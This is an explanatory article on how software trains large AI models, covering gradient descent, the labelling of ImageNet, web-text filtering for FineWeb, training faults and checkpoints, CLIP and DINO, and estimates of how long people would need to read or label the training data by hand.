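# How large AI models are trained by software, and why people cannot do it by hand

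## What training is, and which parts of it can be done by hand

A large AI model, such as the language model behind ChatGPT, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Training is the process of setting these numbers. Training software starts with random values, runs the model on an example, compares the output with the answer attached to that example (the label), and changes the parameters slightly so that the output would be closer to the label next time. It repeats this with a very large number of other examples. Engineers write this software and decide what goes into it, but they do not write the parameters themselves.

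A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The label is the token that actually comes next in the text, such as "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the labels come from the text itself. Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the label. The loss is low if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent and high if it gave 1 per cent.

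### One gradient step, with numbers

A model with a single parameter, w, could predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by w. Suppose the training example is a ride of 3 kilometres that cost 12 euros, and w starts at 2. The model's output is 2 × 3 = 6, while the label is 12. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (6 − 12)² = 36.

The software next calculates which way to move w. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, or gradient, as 2 × (output − label) × distance, which here is 2 × (−6) × 3 = −36. The minus sign means that the loss falls as w rises. To take one gradient step, the software multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate (say 0.01), and subtracts the result from w: 2 − 0.01 × (−36) = 2.36. The model now predicts a fare of 7.08, and the loss has dropped to 24.2. A second step raises w to about 2.66. After twenty steps w is 3.96, close to 4, where the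 prediction is exact.

People chose to square the error and to set the learning rate at 0.01. The learning rate determines how fast w moves and whether it settles, as Widrow and Hoff (1960) showed for the one-parameter case in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*. By their formulas, a rate of 1/18 would bring w to 4 in a single step, and any rate above 1/9 would move it further from 4 with each step. Where w settles depends on the data. If we add a second ride, 5 kilometres for 15 euros, which on its own would give a w of 3, the value with the lowest total loss is about 3.26. Nobody chose that value, and it doesn't fit either ride exactly.

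A large model takes the same step with all its parameters at once, and each parameter needs its own slope. These slopes were long hard to compute in networks with several layers, because changing one parameter in the middle can affect the output in complicated ways. In the 1960s nobody knew how to train such networks efficiently. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes the solution, backpropagation, which a 1986 paper made popular. The software computes the slopes for the last layer, uses them to compute the slopes for the layer before it, and works backwards to the first layer.

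Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, teaches a model to predict large amounts of collected data. In older computer vision work, the word meant training a model on labelled photographs before giving it a new task (Li and Krishna, 2022, *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*). Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model answers and acts. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, Heise's news report on the International AI Safety Report.

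Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces several attempts at a task, such as solutions to one mathematics problem, and a grader scores each of them. The grader may be a fixed check of the final answer or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The software then uses gradient steps like the one above to adjust the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. It does this without labels that give the correct output token by token.

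### Four jobs, once all done by hand

"Automated training" can mean automating any of four jobs: changing the parameters, choosing the data, supplying the labels or scores, and checking the process. A claim may be true of one job and false of another, so we begin with a machine on which people did all four.

In about 1960, Widrow and Hoff built Adaline, a machine the size of a lunch pail that an operator trained by hand. It sorted simple patterns, such as the letters T, G and F, which the operator drew on a four-by-four grid of switches. Its parameters were the settings of 17 knobs, one for each switch and one for a general threshold. The operator entered a pattern (the data), set another switch to the desired output (the label), and read the error off a meter. He then turned every knob by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, so that each removed one seventeenth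 of it. This amounts to a gradient step with the learning rate set to cancel the whole error at once. Adjusting for the next pattern usually brought back a little of the earlier error, so the operator repeated the process. In one experiment, Widrow and Hoff also checked the results by hand after each adjustment, running all six training patterns through the machine and plotting the sum of the squared errors. Adaline could usually adapt after ten to twenty patterns.

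Adaline is a narrow exception to the rule that nobody changes a neural network's parameters by hand. The operator turned the knobs, but arithmetic determined how far. Widrow and Hoff called the routine "purely mechanical" and said it required "no thought on the part of the operator". They were already working on electronics to do the operator's job. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, from the same period, used electric motors to turn its knobs. Apart from hand-adjusted devices like Adaline, neural networks have always had their parameters changed automatically, and even with those devices no person judged what a parameter should be. People kept doing the other three jobs for much longer.

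### ImageNet and its 49,000 labellers

The best-known case of labelling by hand is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. She had earlier built a collection of 9,000 images, which she checked herself over a few months. For ImageNet she wanted pictures of nearly everything that has a name, and she took her categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning.

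*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how software did the first part of the work by sending each category's synonyms, in English and four other languages, to several image search engines. It gathered over 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but most were wrong. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reports that 26 per cent of the candidates for mammals were correct, ranging from 80 per cent for the bottlenose dolphin to 1 per cent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore of Madagascar.

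People then had to throw out the rest, and Li calculated how long that would take. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people checking every image and a speed of two images a second, the job would take 600 million seconds of labour, or about 19 years of nonstop work for one person. At eight hours a day and 250 days a year, it would take about 83 years. Princeton undergraduates started the work, but the team soon saw that such a small group would take far too long.

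The team also considered letting software do part of the labelling. Li and Deng (2017) recall in *Where have we been?* that they decided against it because machine-made labels could be no better than the best algorithms of the day, which ImageNet was meant to improve on. The objection was serious at the time, and it applies to any attempt to train a model on another model's judgements.

The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a category's definition above a set of candidate images and clicked on the images that matched. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that they only had to decide whether an image belonged to the category already proposed for it. Some workers did not read the definitions, so the team added a quiz. The definitions mattered because a word like "keyboard" can also mean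 a rack with hooks for keys.

Workers also disagreed, and software settled the disagreements. For each category, at least ten people voted on a sample of images, and the software used their votes to estimate how likely a given set of votes was to be right. Two yes votes out of two meant a 97 per cent chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83 per cent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The software then collected votes on each remaining image until the estimate passed a set threshold. As a check, Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people inspect the images in 80 randomly chosen categories, and on average 99.7 per cent were correct. That is a strong result, though it covers only mammal and vehicle categories, and only 80 of the 5,247 categories in the collection at that point.

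Published figures for the size of the effort vary by date and source. The 2009 paper reported 3.2 million images, and Li counted 11 million by April 2010. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, gives more than 14 million for 2010, and Li and Krishna give 15 million in 21,841 categories. Li and Deng report that 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. The crowd can hardly have started in 2007, however, because Li dates the team's discovery of crowdsourcing to the summer of 2008 and records no images in July of that year. Understanding AI reports that the work took two years.

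So people can label millions of examples, but only if tens of thousands of people do the work and the question is easy. Li and Krishna point out that Mechanical Turk could not produce a good set of labelled medical images, because few people have the expertise to label them and the law restricts who may see the data.

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto used ImageNet to train AlexNet, the network that set off the current AI boom. Crowd workers had labeled the images, and software set all 60 million of the network's parameters.

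### What counts as a manual label

Even in ImageNet, software found the pictures, proposed the categories and counted the votes. The labels were manual because people looked at each picture and could reject it. This suggests a working definition in which a label is manual if a person examined and judged that particular example, and training then uses the judgement as the answer.

Two other collections of the time are clear cases, one of manual labelling and the other of automatic labelling. In the ESP game, two players saw the same image and typed words for it, hoping to match each other. Deng and colleagues found that players mostly typed general words such as "bird", and that a label like "bank" did not show which kind of bank was meant. TinyImage contains 80 million small pictures, found by entering WordNet's words into search engines, and each picture's label is the word used to find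 it. Nobody looked at the pictures to check the labels, and perhaps 10 to 25 per cent were right.

A caption that a person wrote for a photograph on the web is harder to classify. Someone who writes "best day ever" under a photograph of a dog is talking to friends, not answering a question about what the picture shows, so the caption is useless as a label. Training software that pairs the photograph with the caption treats the caption as an answer, though no person has judged it to be one. The caption is human-made data, like the text of a novel or a forum post. People can therefore have written everything a model learns from without anyone having labelled any of it.

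A thumbs-up that a user gives to a chatbot's reply does count as a manual label, because the user read that reply and judged it, even if nobody paid for the judgement. But it gives little information, since one click covers the whole reply and doesn't show whether the user liked the facts or the tone. The user also has no definition to read and no quiz to take, and no second person votes on the reply. The label applies only to that reply. If a company trains a reward model on a hundred thousand such clicks and the model then scores ten million other replies, only the hundred thousand clicks are manual labels.

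People can also write a rule for software to apply. Suppose an employee writes "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty" and software applies this rule to a million pairs of answers. The rule may influence the model more than any number of labels chosen by hand, but the resulting labels are not manual, because the employee did not judge any of the pairs herself.

ImageNet's organisers used a rule of this type. For a later competition, they wanted to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 400,000 images, which Li and Deng count as 80 million yes-or-no answers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how they reduced the cost by arranging the questions in a hierarchy. If a worker sees no animal in a picture, software can record that it contains no cat and no horse without asking. This inference is safe because every cat and every horse is an animal.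 The rule about uncertainty has no such guarantee. It might reward honest doubt in one pair and evasion in the next, and its author can find out only by reading some of the pairs.

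## How software trains a model on text and images

Pretraining needs no labellers, because the next token in a text serves as the label. Developers now use a great deal of text for it. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Most newer models with published parameters were trained on more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi reports 15.1 trillion for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and 22 trillion for four smaller ones.

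### Collecting and cleaning the text

Developers often treat the preparation of this text as a trade secret. However, the company Hugging Face released both FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, and the code used to make it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains each step and the experiment behind it.

They began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved since 2007, and took all 96 snapshots then available. A web page is mostly code, menus and boilerplate, so a program has to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies extracted text, but the team found too many menus in it, so they looked at the output of other extraction programs and chose one. To confirm the choice, they trained one small model on Common Crawl's text and another on the text from the program they chose, then gave both models the same tests. They repeated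 this kind of experiment at every later step, training more than 70 models of 1.71 billion parameters each. This took about 80,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training.

Software first applied simple filters. It dropped pages from a list of adult sites, then estimated how likely each remaining page was to be in English and dropped those that scored below 0.65. Other rules removed pages with repetitive text. Engineers set the 0.65 and the other thresholds once, and the software used them to decide whether to keep each page. About 36 trillion tokens were left.

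Next comes the removal of duplicates, since the same article or licence text can appear on thousands of sites. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so the software gives each page a short fingerprint. It lists all the runs of five consecutive words on the page and puts them through 112 hash functions, each of which turns a run of words into a number. For each function it keeps only the smallest number. Two pages share a given smallest number with a probability equal to s, the fraction of their five-word runs that they have in common. The software sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

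1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5 per cent for pages that share half of their runs, 77 per cent for pages that share three quarters, and almost 100 per cent for pages that share nine tenths. The engineers chose the numbers 14 and 8 to catch pages that are at least 75 per cent alike. The software finds the clusters of duplicates and keeps one page from each at random.

The team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, which deleted up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest ones. The software had worked as designed, and only training models on the remaining 4 trillion tokens could show that the design was bad. Those models did little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. To find out why, the team trained one model on the text that the software had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text that it had thrown out. The discarded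 text produced the better model. The researchers read samples and found more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords in the text that the software had kept. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and so appear in later snapshots too, while junk is often unique. The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

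The last set of rules concerns the look of a page. Some came from C4, an older collection, and drop pages that contain a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". The team rejected another C4 rule, which deletes every line without punctuation at its end, because it removed about 30 per cent of all tokens. To find rules of their own, they computed more than 50 statistics for a good and a bad version of the 2013 snapshot and looked for values that were common only in the bad one. This gave 16 candidates. After testing each on a small model, they kept three, which drop a page if

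- no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 per cent.

A rule can delete good text and still pass such a test. Meta's software deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. People who read the results saw that the rule removed menus and cookie warnings, as intended, but also some common lines of good text. Models trained on the remaining text still scored much better, so Meta kept the rule.

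### Filters that are themselves trained

A page can pass all these rules and still be of little use for training a model. To select pages by content, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The engineers wrote the rating instructions, which gave a page points for each criterion it met. They also told the model to look for primary and middle school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as summaries of research papers.

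Running such a large model on every page would have been expensive, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. An existing program turned each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula turned the list into a score. Gradient steps on 410,000 of the rated pages set the weights in the formula. The team tested the classifier on the other 50,000, counting a page as right if the large model had given it at least 3 points. The classifier reached 82 per cent on a measure that combines the share of its selected pages that were right with the share of the right pages that it selected. This figure doesn't measure how often a teacher would have agreed.

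The classifier then scored all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 GPU-hours. The engineers tried several cut-offs and settled on a minimum score of 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9 per cent of the original. This smaller dataset is called FineWeb-Edu. A small model trained on it scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields 25 per cent. A small model trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb scored 33 per cent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57 per cent and the FineWeb model scored 46 per cent.

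FineWeb-Edu shows that a model's ratings can be very useful for selecting data. But the model that gave the ratings was about forty times larger than the models that benefited, so this does not quite answer the objection of ImageNet's organisers that machine-made labels are only as good as the model behind them. Meta comes closer to answering it. Meta used Llama 2 to judge whether web documents met its quality requirements, trained small classifiers on those judgements, and used the classifiers to select text for the much stronger Llama 3. Many other things changed between the two models, however, so it is hard to say how much the filter contributed.

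Such a filter also changes the mix of topics in the training data. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it are better at predicting Wikipedia and academic text and worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. The engineers filtered for educational value, but the filter also favoured some kinds of English.

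After filtering the text, engineers decide how much of each kind to use. The mix for Llama 3 was roughly 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. A classifier sorted web pages by topic so that the team could reduce subjects that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The engineers then trained small models on different mixes and used the results to predict how a large model would do on each. While the large model was training, they added more mathematics, more non-English text and more recent web pages, and cut back sources that had turned out to be poor.

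Developers differ in how they treat machine-written text. DeepSeek filters out web pages that software has generated in bulk, to lower the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality in models that train on other models' output. The K2-Horizon team produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, including worked solutions to mathematics problems and rewritten documents. The two policies are compatible because the K2-Horizon team controls how its text is made, while a developer who copies the web cannot control what is there. People therefore did not write all of the text that models learn from.

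### From text to gradient steps

A program called a tokenizer cuts the cleaned text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers choose the vocabulary's size, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4 and about 250,000 for the larger K2-Horizon models. For Llama 3, Meta took 100,000 tokens from an existing vocabulary and added 28,000 to cover languages other than English better. An English token in Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters, compared with 3.17 in Llama 2, so the same number of tokens holds about a quarter more text.

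The software then packs the tokens into sequences of equal length and groups the sequences into batches. For most of Llama 3's pretraining, a sequence had 8,192 tokens. The engineers started with batches of 4 million tokens, which made training more stable. They later raised the size to 8 million and then 16 million, which made training more efficient. At the largest size, the software divided the GPUs into 128 groups of 128, and each group processed 16 sequences at a time.

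The model predicts every token in a sequence from the tokens before it, so a batch of 16 million tokens provides about 16 million labels, slightly more than the number of images in ImageNet. The software uses all of them for a single gradient step. DeepSeek-V4's largest batches have 94.4 million tokens.

The loss for one token is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the text reads "she put the kettle on the stove", and the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. If further training raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. At 0.90 it would be only 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.61, so the formula punishes a model heavily for treating the true word as almost impossible. For a batch of N tokens, the software takes the average:

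L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens has a loss of ln 128,000, or 11.76. The largest K2-Horizon model had an average loss of 0.88 near the end of its first phase of pretraining, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.41 for a typical token. The engineers then changed the mix of data. The loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps and was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase. It was higher because the new text was different, not because the model had become worse, and losses can only be compared when they are measured on the same kind of text.

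To lower the loss, the software calculates its slopes, which measure how the loss changes as other values change. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With the standard conversion, the slope for the true token's score is its probability minus 1, and the slope for any other token's score is that token's probability. If the true token, "stove", has a probability of 0.20 and "table" has 0.30, the slopes are −0.80 and +0.30. A gradient step pushes the score of "stove" up strongly and the score of "table" down a little. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter affected these scores, and the software combines the results from all the GPUs and changes every parameter at once.

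Engineers set the learning rate, usually as a schedule for the whole run, but they do not choose any of these changes. For the largest Llama 3 model, the rate rose to 0.00008 over the first 8,000 steps and then fell slowly towards a hundredth of that. The K2-Horizon team kept the rate at its peak throughout pretraining for all but the smallest model, and afterwards averaged the parameters of several late versions, which has a similar effect to lowering the rate.

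Training the largest Llama 3 model took about a million steps. Based on the GPU speeds Meta reported, a step with the largest batch took about six seconds. In that time the software made about 16 million predictions and adjusted the model's 405 billion parameters.

### Checkpoints, faults and repairs

All the GPUs in a run have to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. To avoid starting again from the beginning, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other numbers it needs to continue. Engineers choose the interval, which was about 250 steps in the K2-Horizon runs (8.4 billion tokens for the largest model).

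Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model, about one every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven were planned, for example to update the machines' software or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automatic systems dealt with nearly all of them, and people had to do significant manual work only three times. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

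Three repairs in 54 days is very few, but the count may leave out smaller jobs because Meta does not define "significant". It also covers only repairs, so it leaves out the times an engineer stopped the run to change the data. Those counted as planned interruptions, although changing the data can affect the model far more than replacing a GPU.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published figures that separate the two more clearly. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe two pretraining jobs on 9,600 GPUs, one of three months and one of one month. Useful training took up as much as 97 per cent of the time. The paper sorts the incidents by how the system resolved them:

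| How the system resolved the incident | Three-month job | One-month job |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a machine after a clear error and restarted | 128 | 71 |
| Removed suspect machines after a fault without a clear error | 15 | 9 |
| Returned to an earlier version of the code | 12 | 14 |
| Restarted with people's changes to code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

People's changes account for 11 per cent of the incidents in the longer job and 25 per cent in the shorter one. The engineers had started with a basic version of the training code and kept improving it, and the system installed each new version in about a minute. Wan and colleagues do not count the incidents that needed manual repair, so there is no figure to compare directly with Meta's three.

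The second row of the table involves a trade-off that engineers made in advance. When a job hangs without an error message, the system compares what the machines were doing when they stopped, then removes a whole group of about eight, though usually only one or two are faulty. This removes some working machines but gets the other thousand or so back to work sooner than searching for the exact fault would. The software still misses some faults. A GPU can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and since every step combines the results of all GPUs, one bad result can spoil the update for the entire model. On ByteDance's machines, a diagnostic tool from the chip maker Nvidia finds only 70 per cent of these cases, so the company wrote further tests of its own. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to identify the faulty machines.

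Not every developer has this machinery. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, reports that someone had to requeue the job by hand every time an error interrupted it. This work involves no judgement about the model, and the report notes that a standard feature of the queueing software could have reduced it.

Training can also go wrong while the hardware works perfectly. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss that had been falling smoothly. The K2-Horizon team wrote a monitor that reads the last 35 minutes of losses every half hour. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and rises above 1.2 at least once, the monitor returns the run to the last checkpoint before the trouble began. If the losses meet only a looser test, the monitor just messages the engineers. The engineers have to choose the thresholds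 for each run, and a change of data can make the thresholds useless. The average loss at the end of the second phase was 0.98, which would already have been above the 0.97 threshold. Nothing prevents the monitor from returning the run to the same checkpoint over and over.

Pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model went back by more than one checkpoint interval 40 times. The team does not say how many of these rollbacks were started by the monitor and how many by people. People probably started some of them. One run of a smaller model went back 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens, which is hard to attribute to a program that checks half an hour of training at a time.

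Rolling back training does not remove the cause of a spike, and DeepSeek found that its spikes kept returning. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small networks. By studying failed training, engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in these networks, which the routing seemed to make worse. They found two remedies: limiting the values to a fixed range, and having the router use a slightly older copy of the parameters. Because the second remedy slows training, software turns it on only after detecting a spike and doing a short rollback, then later turns it off. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

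### Matching pictures to captions

Models learn from images through the same cycle of batches, losses and gradient steps, but a picture has no next word to serve as its label. One solution is to use its caption. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The training method, called contrastive learning, makes the two lists more similar if the picture and caption belong together and less similar if they do not.

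The software measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For a batch of N pairs, it compares every picture with every caption. A batch of three might look like this:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bridge at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
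| Picture of the bicycle | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Picture of the bridge | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model then has to pick the right caption for each picture. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of picture i and caption j, the probability it gives to the right one is

p(caption i | picture i) = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / [exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + exp(sᵢ_N/τ)]

where τ, the temperature, is a small number that makes differences in similarity count for more. With τ at 0.1, the three values for the dog become 3, 1 and 2, and their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4. The probability of the right caption is 20.1 / 30.2, or 0.67, and the loss is −ln 0.67, about 0.41. The bicycle has a loss of 0.24 and the bridge one of 0.86. The software does the same in the other direction, picking the right picture for each caption, and averages everything:

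L = −(1/2N) × Σ [ln p(caption i | picture i) + ln p(picture i | caption i)]

The loss for this batch is 0.50, while guessing would give ln 3, or 1.10. Most of the loss comes from the bridge image, which is as similar to the bicycle's caption as to its own. A gradient step will move the bridge image closer to its own caption and further from the bicycle's.

The engineers choose the two networks and the batch size. The right caption for each picture comes from whoever put the picture on the web, and the software creates wrong answers by pairing the picture with the other captions in the batch. The software has no way to check that those captions are wrong, so if a batch contains two photographs of dogs on beaches, the loss counts the second photograph's caption as wrong for the first, even though it fits.

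A trained CLIP model can also serve as a filter, and researchers used one this way to build LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how software searched Common Crawl for images with alternative text, which websites can add to describe a picture to people who cannot see it. The software downloaded the images and discarded those with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of data. About 50 billion pairs of images and text remained, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering.

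CLIP then scored how similar each picture was to its text. The software dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that this removed about 90 per cent of the pairs. That left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion had English text.

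In the batch of three above, a threshold of 0.28 would keep the dog and the bicycle and discard the bridge, although its caption is correct. The filter removes pairs that CLIP fails to match, including good captions for things CLIP has not learned to recognise. Similarity also doesn't show whether anything else is wrong with a picture. The finished collection had an estimated 700 million duplicates. After links to suspected images of child sexual abuse were found in it, its makers released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs.

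### Learning from pictures alone

A model can also learn from pictures that have no captions at all. Meta's DINO models do this with two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a different view of the same picture, for example the whole dog and only its head, and the software trains the student to produce the same output as the teacher. The teacher's output is the label. Gradient steps change only the student, while the teacher follows it slowly:

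teacher = m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

If m is 0.99 and a parameter in the student moves from 1 to 2, the same parameter in the teacher moves from 1 to 1.01. To match the teacher, the student has to detect what the two views share, which is mostly the object they show. The two networks could also match by giving the same output for every picture, so the engineers add corrections to prevent this.

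*DINOv3* (2025) describes the third version, whose largest model has 6.7 billion parameters. Its images came from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures, according to a medical imaging study that uses the model, *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Automatic selection reduced the pool to 1.689 billion images, according to the ultrasound study *UltraBench 2* (2026), which is more than a hundred times the size of ImageNet. The longer training gradually made large models worse at capturing the details in a picture, so the engineers added a second objective to the loss that keeps the relations between small patches of the image stable.

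*DINOv3* presents self-supervised learning as a way to "eliminate the dependency on manual annotations". Training the network itself doesn't require these annotations, but the network outputs only a list of numbers. To turn those numbers into a word such as "dog", someone still has to train a further layer on labelled pictures. *UltraBench 2* adapted DINOv3 to ultrasound images in the same way for its tests.

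## Could people do it by hand? The argument from scale

The usual reason for automating training is that people could not do the work themselves. This is clearly true of one of the four jobs, changing the parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. A person resetting one per second would need about 56,000 years of full-time work for a single gradient step, and training took about a million steps. If everyone alive took part, completing all the steps would take about seven years, not counting the time needed to calculate the new values.

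Choosing the data and supplying the labels or scores are less clear, because people once did both by hand. The argument that they cannot do so for a large model has five premises:

1. There are too many examples.
2. Each judgement takes real time.
3. Developers cannot hire or pay enough people.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts do not exist until the run produces them, and the run has to wait for their scores.
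5. Every example needs a judgement.

If the last premise is false, people might still be able to do the part of the work that matters, however many examples there are.

### Reading all the text

If a token is three quarters of an English word, 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, are 11.25 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 45 billion minutes to read them, or 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a figure of 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, which would take 825,000 person-years to read. To finish in a year, DeepSeek would need 825,000 full-time readers, about 17 times the number of people who labelled ImageNet, just to read the text without deciding anything about it.

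The assumed reading speed is fair. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, and that the fastest confirmed speed is no more than 800. Readers reached that speed only in a laboratory, with the words appearing one after another in the same place. DeepSeek's text would take 1.2 million person-years to read at 175 words a minute, 690,000 at 300, and 258,000 at 800.

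Converting tokens to words is less reliable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a strong focus on Korean, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens of text. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers the team tried, partly because Motif's vocabulary has single tokens for some groups of words. Training data also contains computer code and mathematics, which people read more slowly than 250 words a minute. The totals could easily be wrong by a third, but they would still be too large for people to manage.

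These figures are also too low in one respect, because people who choose the data have to read what they reject as well as what they keep. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that Common Crawl holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, and each hundred trillion would take 3.3 million person-years to read. Software can remove duplicates and menus first, but the remaining text may change while the model is training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers began with a target of about 20 trillion tokens, or 500,000 person-years of reading, and later switched to an updated collection.

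The published token counts for recent models do not show the 3.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for language datasets. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in 2026 are only about twice what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

### Looking at every picture

Pictures are much quicker to check. A two-second glance at each of the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would take about 1,600 person-years. Split among ImageNet's 49,000 workers, that is only 66 hours each. If three people looked at every picture, as Li assumed in her estimate for ImageNet, each worker would need about five weeks.

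However, LAION-5B contains only the pictures that passed the CLIP filter. To do that filtering by hand, people would have had to look at all 50 billion candidates. This would take about 13,900 person-years, which is still possible for a very large crowd.

People can tell at a glance whether a caption fits a picture, but writing a new one takes longer. At one minute each, captioning the 5.85 billion pictures would take about 49,000 person-years, equal to a full year's work by everyone who labelled ImageNet.

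A careful description also takes much longer than a minute. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, measured how long people took to caption video clips of about six seconds. The captions had to cover the people, the setting, the movement and the camera work, and ran to about 400 words. A model drafted each caption, a trained annotator wrote down what was wrong or missing, and the model revised the draft. Even with this help, each clip took 15 minutes, not counting an earlier round in which people labelled features such as the camera angle. Untrained crowd workers who wrote from scratch also took 15 minutes, but they produced only 110 words and often made serious mistakes. One called an ordinary building a "circular tower" because a fisheye lens had bent its outline.

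Describing every picture in LAION-5B at 15 minutes each would take 731,000 person-years, nearly as long as reading DeepSeek's text. A still picture needs fewer words than a clip, so describing them all well would probably take between 49,000 and 731,000 person-years.

### What the work would cost

Cen and colleagues paid their captioners a base rate of $30 for ten clips, which comes to $12 an hour. The following table applies this wage to all the tasks above. It leaves out management, training and second opinions.

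| Task | Time needed | Person-years | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at 5.85 billion pictures | 2 seconds each | 1,600 | $39 million |
| Glance at 50 billion pictures | 2 seconds each | 13,900 | $333 million |
| Describe 5.85 billion pictures briefly | 1 minute each | 49,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Describe 5.85 billion pictures in detail | 15 minutes each | 731,000 | $17.6 billion |
| Read 15 trillion tokens | 250 words a minute | 375,000 | $9 billion |
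| Read 33 trillion tokens | 250 words a minute | 825,000 | $19.8 billion |

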